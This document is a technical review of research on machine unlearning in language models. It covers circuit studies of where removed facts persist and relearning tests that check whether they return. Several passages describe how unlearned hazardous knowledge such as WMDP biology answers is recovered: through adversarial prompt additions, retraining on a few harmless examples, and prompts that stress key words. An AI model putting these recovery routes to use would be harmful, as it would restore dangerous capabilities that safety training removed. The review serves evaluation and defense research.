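The distinction matters most for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. None of these benchmarks compares forgetting with and without written reasoning. Qian and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, and Wang and colleagues tested a Qwen3.5 model, all from families that can reason at length. But Qian and colleagues report a single accuracy for each type of question, and Wang and colleagues measure forgetting with multiple-choice questions about individual facts.

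Written reasoning could help or hinder the recovery of a removed fact. It gives a model more chances to use the facts it retains, and models generally combine facts better when they write out the steps. The steps may also reveal the removed fact even when the final answer is a refusal, so checking only the final answer would miss the leak. However, writing out the steps requires the model to state the removed fact, which unlearning has made less likely.

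Asking a model the same question with and without written reasoning would help show whether it has stored the answer or is working it out from other facts. Suppose a model has lost the fact that Louis Joseph was French, and is asked which continent he came from. If it answers "Europe" when it has to respond immediately but goes wrong when it writes out the steps, it has probably stored a direct link between his name and the continent. If it answers correctly only when it writes out the steps, it is more likely to be working the answer out from other facts, such as his family or where he lived.

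## Circuit studies of knowledge that survives unlearning

Some researchers have looked inside edited and unlearned models to find out which components still carry the old knowledge. Their results suggest that, for single facts, many methods damage the parts of a model that read a fact out but leave the fact itself in earlier layers. There is far less evidence about chains of facts.

### How researchers find a circuit

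Researchers call the connections between a circuit's components edges. Components are connected through the residual stream, so each one has an edge to every later one. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each. If we count a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs, the model has about 387,000 edges.

The direct way to test an edge is activation patching. Suppose the clean prompt is "Louis Joseph was a citizen of" and the corrupted prompt names someone from Chile instead. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the activation on one edge with its value from the corrupted run. If L measures how strongly the model prefers "France" to "Chile", the importance of edge e is

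|L(clean prompt, with e = e_corr) − L(clean prompt)|

This takes a separate run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut called edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of all the edges at once. It measures how steeply L responds to a tiny change in the activation on an edge, then multiplies that slope by the size of the full replacement:

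Δₑ L = (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e_clean

The activation is a list of numbers, so the formula multiplies each number's change by its own slope and adds up the results. If one number drops from 2.0 to 0.5 and its slope is 0.4, it contributes −0.6. The calculation needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the step that computes slopes during ordinary training. The researcher averages the size of each edge's score over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages as the circuit.

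The shortcut assumes that L changes linearly, but it often doesn't. When Syed and colleagues compared their scores with activation patching in a small model, the scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects. For some of the highest-scoring edges, L changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the shortcut overestimated their importance. Even so, on two of three tasks, the shortcut was better than a much slower automated method at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand. Those circuits may contain mistakes.

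Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, describe a refinement called EAP-IG, which averages the slope over a series of inputs between the clean and corrupted prompts:

EAP-IG(e) = Δa · ∫₀¹ ∂L(x(α))/∂b dα
x(α) = x_clean + α(x_corr − x_clean)

Here Δa is the change in the activation where the edge starts, and b is the activation where it ends. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, so the score accounts for slopes that level off along the way.

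Like causal tracing, neither version can tell storage from transport.

### Looking up a fact and reading it out

When a model names Michael Jordan's sport, MLP layers first look up information about him, then attention heads and later MLPs extract the answer. Damage to either step would change the answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters which step a developer changes.

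They use the term output tracing for methods that rank components by their effect on the model's final answer, such as causal tracing and attribution patching. They expected these methods to favour the extraction step, whose components affect the answer most directly. An edit there could look precise but leave the fact in the model. A different prompt or some retraining could then recover it.

To find the lookup step, they trained simple classifiers called probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, then chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Probing this way works only when there are a few possible answers, so for a second dataset of assorted facts they instead looked for the components that affect the answer directly, then for the MLP layers that act through those components.

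The comparison covered Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. In one task, the researchers trained each model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen components. The main experiments therefore replaced facts instead of just removing them. Other loss terms protected the remaining athletes and how the model handled ordinary text. Output tracing and fact lookup had the same number of trainable weights.

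The edits to the lookup layers held up much better when the question format changed. On multiple-choice questions, models with these edits chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models with any other kind of edit. They also withstood retraining better. Retraining each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes recovered up to 63% of the original facts about the other half after output-tracing edits, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits. A random guess among three sports would be right a third of the time, so the models with fact-lookup edits were probably still giving many of the false answers they had learned.

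The probes help explain the difference. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose facts had not changed, then applied them to the edited athletes. In models edited by output tracing, the probes still read the true sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, the true sport was harder to read than in any other group, and the false one appeared earlier and more consistently. Output tracing had apparently left the fact in place and changed how the model used it later.

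This suggests that a developer can remove a single fact without editing attention. If the early MLP layers no longer supply Jordan's sport, the extraction heads have nothing to extract. However, edits confined to MLP layers chosen by causal tracing were also easy to reverse, so a layer's role in recall matters more than whether it is an MLP.

The study also bears on the claim that unlearning leaves attention intact. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues used training to switch individual weights off instead of adjusting them. When any weight in the model could be switched off, training switched off a larger share of the extraction heads and extraction MLPs than of the lookup layers. If ordinary unlearning behaves the same way, it spares the early MLP layers used for lookup, which is nearly the reverse of the claim.

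None of these tests involved a chain of facts. Removing an athlete's sport at the lookup step should also break chains that begin with the athlete, since they need the same fact. But Biran and colleagues found that models may use later layers to look up the second fact in a chain, so an edit to the early layers could miss it.

The researchers also found a limit to retraining as a test. In another task, they made the models answer "golf" for every athlete in one sport, such as basketball. Every version relearned the correct sport easily, whichever components they had edited. A model retrained on half of the basketball players can reasonably generalise to the rest, so its answers reveal little about what knowledge it kept after the edit. The same problem would affect many composed capabilities, where a few examples may be enough to teach a general rule.

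### Why some facts are harder to remove

Cheng and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. They took a set of facts that developers might want to remove and asked whether a model's circuits reveal in advance which ones will resist. Their circuit-guided unlearning difficulty score works in three steps:

1. They run gradient ascent with a retain term and search the forget set for two small reference groups. The hard group contains examples that the model still predicts well afterwards, and the easy group contains examples that it predicts badly. They repeat this with five random seeds and keep the examples that come up every time.
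2. They find the circuit for each group in the original model, along with a circuit for every individual example. Each circuit is a list of which edges are present.
3. They measure how similar an example's circuit is to the easy circuit (s_E) and to the hard one (s_H), and combine the two:

difficulty = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

The score is 0 for a circuit identical to the easy one and 1 for a circuit identical to the hard one. An example with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.6 scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, so it should be fairly easy to remove.

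The researchers used the scores to build new forget sets from TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, and ran the same unlearning methods on each. The table gives unlearning efficacy, which is 100 minus the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Efficacy was 22.0 before unlearning. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and UNDIAL trains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions.

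| Method | Standard forget set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

The hard sets lowered efficacy by 14.1 points on average, and the easy sets raised it by 3.3. Removing the hard sets also did slightly more damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. In a second test, which removed users' film preferences from recommendation models, hard sets lowered efficacy by about 20 points.

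The score predicted difficulty for the unlearning method whose trial run supplied the reference groups, which is unsurprising, but it also predicted difficulty for the other three methods. Scores built from a trial run of UNDIAL agreed fairly well with the original scores, with a correlation of 0.76. Text length had almost no relationship with the score.

The circuits for easy and hard examples differ mainly in depth. Edges more common in easy circuits mostly connect the input to the first MLP layers, or one early MLP layer to another. Edges more common in hard circuits tend to connect later MLP layers, or lead straight to the output. For example, one runs from MLP layer 6 to layer 12, and another from layer 9 to the output.

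Cheng and colleagues also describe the hard circuits as more diffuse. Easy examples reuse the same few edges, while hard examples use many rarer ones. The researchers take this as a sign that models store hard examples redundantly across many components, so unlearning would have to change all those components together. But the measurement counts how often an edge recurs across examples, so the result could also mean that hard examples differ more from one another, even if each has no more routes through the model than an easy example does.

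The evidence about attention is thin. Of the 20 edges that Cheng and colleagues list as most distinctive, ten for each kind of circuit, only one involves an attention head, running from MLP layer 6 to a head in layer 7. They describe this sort of pathway as absent from the easy circuits, but their list shows this edge in 14.6% of the easy circuits and 21.3% of the hard ones.

Attention could matter a great deal in total even though few attention edges made the list. Nearly all the listed edges avoid attention heads altogether, which is striking because only about 150 of the model's 387,000 edges do. But each of those edges carries the output of an entire MLP layer or the whole input, while attention's output is split among 32 heads per layer, so its individual edges could each rank low.

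The language experiments also used single-fact questions about fictional authors, which the model had learned about through brief fine-tuning. Facts learned this way may use different circuits from facts that appeared many times in the original training data. The study also didn't compare the circuits for single facts with those for chains of facts, so "hard" here doesn't mean "relational".

### Old answers in late attention heads

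The best evidence for a link between attention and surviving knowledge comes from research on knowledge editing. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied models that give a new answer after an edit but return to the old one when extra text comes before the question. For example, a model edited to name a new US president may go back to naming the previous president if the prompt first asks about that person.

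In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, succeeded on every plain prompt, but the model returned to the old answer on more than 70% of the prompts with added text. This rate overstates how often that would happen in general, because the researchers had selected prompts that already made edited models return to the old answer.

Researchers traced the reversal by copying activations from a run with the added text into a run without it. Copying the later layers' activations at the last word of the prompt was enough to make the old answer more likely than the new one. The researchers then converted each component's input and output into probabilities over the vocabulary. MLP layers lowered the probability of the old answer, while certain late attention layers raised it.

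Switching off the attention heads that most strongly favoured the old answer partly reversed the effect. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, this lowered the probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised that of the new one from 16.5% to 20.7%. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern.

Xie and colleagues then looked at what these heads write. A head's output matrix W turns its input x into an output z. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the matrix into separate directions:

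z = Wx = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ

Each uᵢ is a direction in which the head can write, and λᵢ sets how strongly it does so for a particular input. The researchers found the directions that most promoted the old answer and translated only those into words. For one head in layer 27, the top five words included the old answer in 64% of cases and the new answer in under 5%.

A similar analysis of unlearning used Llama 3.2 3B, with gradient ascent to remove knowledge of well-known subjects. It covered 50 questions that the model normally refused to answer but would answer after an adversarial addition to the prompt. Late attention heads were again active. Removing the top 5% of directions in those heads lowered the probability of the original answer from 53.95% to 35.12%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 28.97%.

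This shows that some late attention heads help produce answers that unlearning was meant to remove. It is weaker evidence that the heads store those answers. The researchers picked the directions because removing them weakened the old answer, so some drop in its probability was almost certain. They do not report removing the same number of random directions for comparison. The sample was small and included only questions on which unlearning had failed under pressure. The probability covers only the first word or part of a word in each answer.

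The editing experiments give a more specific reason to suspect transport. The added text usually contained or described the old answer, so a head could have copied it from the prompt. The old answer also ranked behind the new one in the early layers at the subject's last word, so the heads were less likely to be retrieving it from there. This objection applies less to the unlearning experiment, because an automated search selected the added text for bringing back the answer, and the text did not need to mention it. But the heads could still have been extracting a fact stored in earlier MLP layers.

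That last possibility fits well with Guo and colleagues' findings. If gradient ascent leaves a fact in the early layers and mainly disturbs its extraction, then a prompt that restores extraction should recover the fact, largely through late attention heads. Switching those heads off would then reduce the old answer even though they don't store the fact themselves. Checking the early layers and the late heads of the same unlearned model could confirm this, but neither study did so.

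### Which words in the question still matter

Unlearning could also block access to a fact by making a model respond differently to the question. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured this from outside the model. They deleted one word or part of a word from the question at a time and recorded the effect on the answer:

C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y)

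Here x is the question, xᵢ is the deleted piece of the question and y is the model's answer. LP is the average log probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. A high C means that the answer depends heavily on the deleted piece. The researchers call the pieces with the highest C key tokens.

The study compared key tokens before and after unlearning in three models, using six versions of existing unlearning methods. The table shows how often the two sets of key tokens were similar, averaged over the methods. It separates questions the model still answered correctly after unlearning from those it now got wrong.

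| Unlearned material | Still correct (%) | Now wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 69.6 | 35.4 |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| WMDP biology questions | 24.3 | 18.0 |

On the news articles, a model that lost an answer had usually also stopped relying on the words that used to support that answer. For example, when asked what pay rise nurses in Scotland's health service had accepted, the model originally answered 6.5% and relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, it answered 7% and relied on those words much less.

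Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works mostly by disrupting a model's focus on key words. As further evidence, they found that prompts emphasising the original key words recovered about half of the lost answers on the news articles and about 31% on the books, without changing the model's weights. For at least those answers, the model must have kept the knowledge, or enough of it to reconstruct the answer.

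The effect was much weaker for hazardous knowledge, with the two groups differing by only 6.3 points on WMDP. Even when a model kept the correct answer, its key tokens stayed similar in fewer than a quarter of cases, so the measure may not work well on this kind of question. The researchers suggest that the multiple-choice format makes a model depend less on the words related to the knowledge. Emphasising key words recovered 54.4% of the lost WMDP answers, but this figure may overstate the recovery because they tried several combinations of key words for each question, and with only four options a model can reach the correct answer by chance.

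The study did not measure attention weights, so these results about what the model focuses on do not show whether unlearning changed the attention layers. Deleting "Scotland" from the question would also have less effect than before if unlearning had damaged an MLP layer that recognises the word.

It is also unclear whether the shift in key tokens caused the wrong answer or resulted from it. The method finds the key tokens for whatever answer the model gives, so when the answer changes from 6.5% to 7%, the key tokens may change too, even if a different kind of damage caused the error. The recovery experiment is therefore better evidence of blocked access than the shift in key tokens.

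### Editing only the circuit

If a circuit carries the unwanted knowledge, a developer could try changing only that circuit. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) introduced a method of this kind, called MANSU. It is meant to make unlearning survive quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer possible values. Unlearning usually makes tiny changes to a very large number of weights, and rounding can erase those changes.

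MANSU uses EAP-IG to find the ten MLP layers that matter most for the hazardous answers and freezes everything else, including attention. Within those layers, it avoids changing the weights most important for retained text. It also enlarges any change that is too small to survive rounding. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | WMDP biology before compression (%) | WMDP biology after compression (%) | MMLU (%) |
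|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | not tested | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

MANSU's forgetting survived compression, but accuracy remained well above chance, and NPO did nearly as well on all three scores. On Qwen3-8B, MANSU removed less knowledge, lowering accuracy from 80.3% to 61.7% before compression.

The method also comes with a way to check whether unlearning has changed the original circuit. Sadhu and colleagues run EAP-IG again after unlearning and calculate

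CAD = Σₑ |sₑ(before) − sₑ(after)| / Σₑ |sₑ(before)|

where sₑ is the score of edge e and CAD stands for circuit attribution divergence. A value near 0 means that the circuit still works as it did, even if the model's answers have changed. MANSU scored 1.14. When the researchers edited the same number of randomly chosen weights instead, the score was 0.74 and the model kept more of the hazardous knowledge, with an accuracy of 50.0%. Choosing the circuit carefully therefore made some difference.

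General damage to a model also raises CAD, so a high score does not prove that the removal was precise. SimNPO scored 1.43 on the same test while reducing the model's MMLU accuracy to 29.5%, close to guessing. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also measure how much the activations outside the circuit have changed.

This method is in some tension with the results on athletes. EAP-IG ranks components by their effect on the answer, so Guo and colleagues would class it as output tracing. All ten layers it selected are at layer 14 or later in a 32-layer model. If the early layers still hold the knowledge, MANSU could score well after compression and still be easy to reverse by retraining. Its results also can't show whether attention matters, because the method only considers editing MLP layers.

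### The missing study of chains

No published study appears to compare the circuits for relational knowledge and single facts component by component, before and after unlearning. Such a study would have to test both types of question on the same model and count changes to attention edges and MLP edges separately. Otherwise, it could show that relational knowledge survives through a different route, but not whether that route depends on attention.

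The closest result is in *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, which summarises a framework for testing unlearned models with increasingly complex questions. The framework first queries a model about a subject, then builds single-hop questions, multi-hop questions that chain facts together, and questions that use other names for the same thing. An analysis of the model's activations found that single-hop questions usually rely on dominant pathways, which unlearning disrupts, while multi-hop questions use alternative pathways that often remain intact.

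This directly supports the idea that chains can survive unlearning because they use different parts of the model. It fits the redundancy explanation at least as well as the attention explanation. The alternative route could run through attention heads that store a relation, or through later MLP layers that hold a second copy of a fact. In the second case, a developer could leave the attention heads unchanged.

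The finding may also depend on the unlearning method, since Qian and colleagues did not consistently find that chains of facts survived unlearning better than single facts. They also note that different prompts may lead a model through different intermediate steps, even when the prompts are versions of the same multi-hop question.

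## What relearning tests recover

A relearning test can detect surviving knowledge without locating it. Researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on limited data and check whether the unwanted answers come back. If they do, either the knowledge survived unlearning but had stopped appearing in the model's answers, or the fine-tuning taught it again. Researchers can tell these explanations apart fairly well for separate facts, but this is much harder for composed knowledge, because a few examples can teach a rule that covers all the rest.

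### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Early relearning tests measured how quickly a model regained supposedly unlearned facts when it was retrained on them. It was unclear what speed would suggest the facts had never been removed, because models also learn new facts quickly. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by dividing the facts into two groups, unlearning both, then retraining the model on one group and testing it only on the other.

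A relearning test works if the facts are independent. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining on the king's date brings back Pac-Man's, the model must have kept it. Retraining can have this effect when unlearning has taught a model to withhold dates in general, because retraining on some dates then teaches it to stop withholding any of them.

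Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the weights. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the original model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, unlearning should have led to the same weights, apart from differences due to chance. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the researchers use accuracy on the second group of facts as a substitute:

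recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The relearning tests covered gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and a method that trains a model on random wrong answers. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and applied each method weakly enough that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on questions about knowledge it was meant to keep.

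| Facts | Where the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of 20th-century events | Original training | Above 88% |
| MMLU exam questions, grouped by subject | Original training | Above 88% |
| WMDP questions, without overlapping ones | Original training | Above 88% |
| Birth years of invented people | Brief extra training | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two methods |

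The recovery rate doesn't account for guessing, which would score 25% on these four-option questions. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. That is 80% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained questions to 25%, the model still did well on the event dates after retraining.

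Two of the three methods may have removed the invented birth years, since a recovery rate below 35% is close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that brief extra training changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. Much of the research on chains and circuits uses facts taught this way, such as the family tree of Wu and colleagues and the invented authors in TOFU. Those results may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from a model's original training.

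To check that retraining can recover hidden facts, the researchers built a model that was certain to still contain them after unlearning. They taught it invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning cut accuracy on the unwanted birth years from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. However, a low score after retraining is weaker evidence that the facts are gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

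### Recovery after unrelated training

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, retrained models on text that had almost nothing in common with the removed knowledge. A handful of harmless examples raised an RMU model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original 64.4%. With NPO, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 52.7%. The accuracy of a model trained only to refuse such questions rose from 27.9% to 57.0%, so RMU was at least as easy to undo as the refusal training it was meant to improve on.

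Both 2024 papers tested methods that newer ones have since surpassed. More recent work examines why training on harmless text brings removed knowledge back, an effect called benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual explanation, that the text shares a topic with the removed knowledge, rested partly on an unfair comparison. In the earlier BLUR benchmark, the texts closest to the removed topic were also longer, so models received more training on them. When the researchers trained models equally on every text and used the best score each model reached, most of the advantage of the closest texts disappeared. Meaningless Latin filler restored answers about Harry Potter about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

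They suggest that shared syntax matters more, and tested this on TOFU. The removed knowledge was the full names of some invented authors, which the model had to give when told where and when each author was born. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words. The researchers measured similarity in wording as

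similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text)

where an edit adds, deletes or changes one character. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one edit and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

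With all three unlearning methods tested, questions about different authors restored more of the missing names than questions about the same authors. In one comparison using gradient ascent, the questions about different authors restored names quickly, while those about the same authors never did. This is striking because the questions about the same authors could include the missing name, as in one about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.

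The researchers argue that unlearning mainly suppresses the standard phrasing of an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", and has less effect on the name that follows. Retraining on any question answered with the same phrasing restores both the phrasing and the name.

A further experiment is evidence against another explanation, that unlearning suppressed the relation linking a place and date of birth to a name, and retraining on other authors restored it. Both kinds of name question share this relation as well as their wording. The researchers reworded the forget-set questions in many different ways before unlearning. After enough unlearning, retraining on the questions about different authors no longer brought the names back. Those questions still involved the same relation, so restoring it was evidently not enough to recover the names. Rewording also reduced the damage to what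 the model was meant to keep, raising the average score on retained authors from 0.16 to 0.31.

This fits the results on inverse and multi-hop questions, where unlearning worked best on questions that resembled the data used for unlearning. When the forget set has little variety, unlearning can suppress one way of answering more than it removes the underlying knowledge.

### Methods that resist retraining

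Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, designed a method called KUnBR to survive the test that Deeb and Roger introduced. They suspected that standard unlearning changes a few layers so that they cover up what the others still contain. KUnBR therefore works in three stages:

1. It runs gradient ascent with a retain term on the whole model.
2. It estimates which blocks of neighbouring layers hold the most unwanted knowledge, based on how strongly the forget-set loss responds to changes in their weights.
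3. It moves each of these blocks into a copy of the original model, freezes everything around it and unlearns again. The surrounding layers cannot change, so they cannot learn to cover up the knowledge. The block then goes back into the unlearned model.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for a cause in the activations. When Llama-3.1-8B reads the forget set, its activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the many others. The researchers call these dominant and minor components. Most of the change that unlearning makes is along the dominant ones. For each component, they measured how much of that change retraining reversed:

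recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r)·v / (h_u − h_o)·v

Here v is the direction of the component, and h_o is the activation in the original model, h_u after unlearning, and h_r after retraining. If the activation along v falls from 10 to 2 during unlearning and rises back to 9 during retraining, the ratio is 7/8, or about 0.88. The ratio was often above 0.9 for dominant components and much lower for minor ones.

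A simplified mathematical model gives the same pattern. It predicts that

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along the component, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. Retraining that reverses 90% of the change along one component would reverse only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats the model's response to training as linear and assumes that the retraining text has the same dominant components as the forget set.

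The resulting method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. The researchers combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original directions, and CIR removes dominant components from each training update.

Both studies tested closely related Llama models on the event dates from Deeb and Roger. The table gives accuracy on the dates left out of retraining.

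| Study | Method | Before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Wen and colleagues | Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| Guo, Wen and colleagues | RMU | 24.2 | 68.3 |
| Guo, Wen and colleagues | KUnBR | 25.9 | 36.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 |
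| Xiao and colleagues | MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 |

In the KUnBR study, the original Llama model scored 63.2% without retraining, and two unlearned models scored higher after retraining. Retraining presumably also makes a model better at handling the question format, which is why Deeb and Roger retrain the original model too before comparing.

KUnBR also resisted retraining on the WMDP questions, where accuracy rose from 29.2% to 38.8% after retraining, compared with 30.5% to 62.4% for gradient ascent with a retain term. KUnBR's results on Zephyr-7B were less consistent. It resisted retraining well on event dates, but on invented birth years its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 47.1%, slightly above the result for gradient ascent with a retain term.

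A low score can also be misleading. On one set of MMLU subjects, KUnBR left the Llama model with 16.5% accuracy, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model might have been favouring certain answer letters, but it might also have been avoiding the right answers, which would require it to retain some information about them.

Combining MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU worked best on the WMDP biology questions. Retraining raised accuracy only from 22.8% to 26.4%, and the model scored 64.5% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% originally. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which had already reduced accuracy after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7%. Without CIR, adding MCU made only a small difference on these questions. CIR also avoids dominant components, so its success fits Xiao and colleagues' explanation.

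A more direct check removed either the dominant components or the same number of random directions. After retraining, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 31.6% with the dominant components removed and 37.6% with random directions removed. On the biology questions, it was 26.4% and 29.7%. That 3.3-point difference is smaller than the margin of error of about 5.5 points that Deeb and Roger give for their own tests.

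A method that acts on the outputs of MLP layers can resist retraining quite well for separate facts, but it may not remove the links between them. According to Xiao and colleagues, dominant components carry what many examples share, and minor components carry what is specific to each one. Many facts share a relation such as country of citizenship. If dominant components carry that relation, MCU would remove individual facts and leave the relation mostly intact. Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

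### Low scores before retraining

The increase in accuracy during retraining is a poor measure of resistance to relearning on its own. In the KUnBR study, retraining raised accuracy on invented birth years by 7 points for both methods, from 71.3% to 78.3% for NPO and from 36.9% to 43.9% for KUnBR, but NPO had removed much less to begin with.

The same problem affects comparisons of how much different methods appear to remove. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Triantafillou gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same brief retraining. They retrained on part of the forget set and did not separate independent facts, so some of the recovery could be new learning. The table shows some of the results for the WMDP biology questions, along with accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects before retraining. ATU barely changed the model, so its results show roughly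 how the original would have responded. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU.

| Method | Biology before retraining (%) | Biology after retraining (%) | Unrelated subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8 | 70.5 | 65.7 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 61.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 |

Among the methods that left the model usable, Adaptive-RMU had the best results before retraining but regained the most accuracy afterward. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, its accuracy rose by 30 points, compared with 27 for RMU and 16 for NPO. All three models ended up within about a point of the original biology score, so each regained roughly what it had lost, and NPO's smaller gain doesn't mean it was more resistant to retraining.

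Retraining recovered nothing after gradient ascent, but this doesn't show resistance to relearning, because the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects was close to guessing. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent also left the model near guessing on everything, but retraining raised accuracy on the unwanted questions by 16.5 points. Some of that gain could come from the model regaining the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which would restore its access to surviving facts on all subjects.

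Retraining can raise a low score by repairing a model that unlearning had damaged. In that case, the low score reflected a broken model, not selective removal. The facts must still have been in the weights if the retraining data could not have taught them. Measuring unrelated and neighbouring knowledge before and after retraining helps to detect this kind of repair. When Llama was retrained after unlearning with Adaptive-RMU, its accuracy on a small set of neighbouring biology questions that it should have kept rose from 47.5% to 77.5%, while its accuracy on unrelated subjects rose by only 3 points. Retraining had restored much of the surrounding subject as well as the unwanted knowledge.

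TRIAGE also measures how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to its own weights. For each weight θᵢ, it calculates

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

over a set of texts, where L is the loss on a text. A large Fᵢ means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions. The framework then compares these values before and after unlearning. Models whose sensitivity to hazardous text had changed more also tended to regain more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This is partly because methods that changed almost nothing had nothing to give back.

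Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of attention and MLP weights. On the biology texts to be forgotten, RMU changed it by 9.4% for attention weights and 4.3% for MLP weights, and NPO changed it by 16.6% and 11.1%. So unlearning did affect attention in these models. However, Ataee and Triantafillou trained adapters in both attention and MLP layers, including for RMU, which other researchers describe as changing only MLP weights. The sensitivity of an attention weight can also change when training alters only the MLPs around it. We can't tell from this result whether the attention layers still extract or combine facts as before.

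### When the facts share a rule

To keep their facts independent, Deeb and Roger removed WMDP questions that tested a skill or overlapped with others. This left 785 of 3,260 questions, though they think most of the discarded ones were probably fine. An early version of their birth-year dataset accidentally repeated a few names with different years, and retraining appeared to recover what unlearning had removed. With unique names, most of that recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. They say the test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, because a capability is hard to divide into independent halves.

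Composed knowledge has the same problem. Suppose a developer wants a model to lose the ability to sort wedding guests by continent of citizenship but keep the separate facts about people and countries. Suppose also that unlearning works perfectly. A tester then retrains the model on the correct continents for 100 guests and asks about 100 others. The model can learn the rule from the examples and apply it to the facts it was meant to keep. It sorts the new guests correctly, and the tester wrongly concludes that the ability had survived unlearning. This is also why retraining revealed so little in the "golf" task of Guo, Syed and colleagues.

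A fair test of composed knowledge needs a control model that has the same separate facts but has never had the ability to combine them. The tester gives both models identical retraining and compares them on new cases:

evidence of survival = accuracy of the unlearned model − accuracy of the control model

If the unlearned model sorts 90% of the new guests correctly and the control sorts 85%, nearly all the apparent recovery is new learning. If the control sorts only 30% correctly, the unlearned model must have retained something useful.

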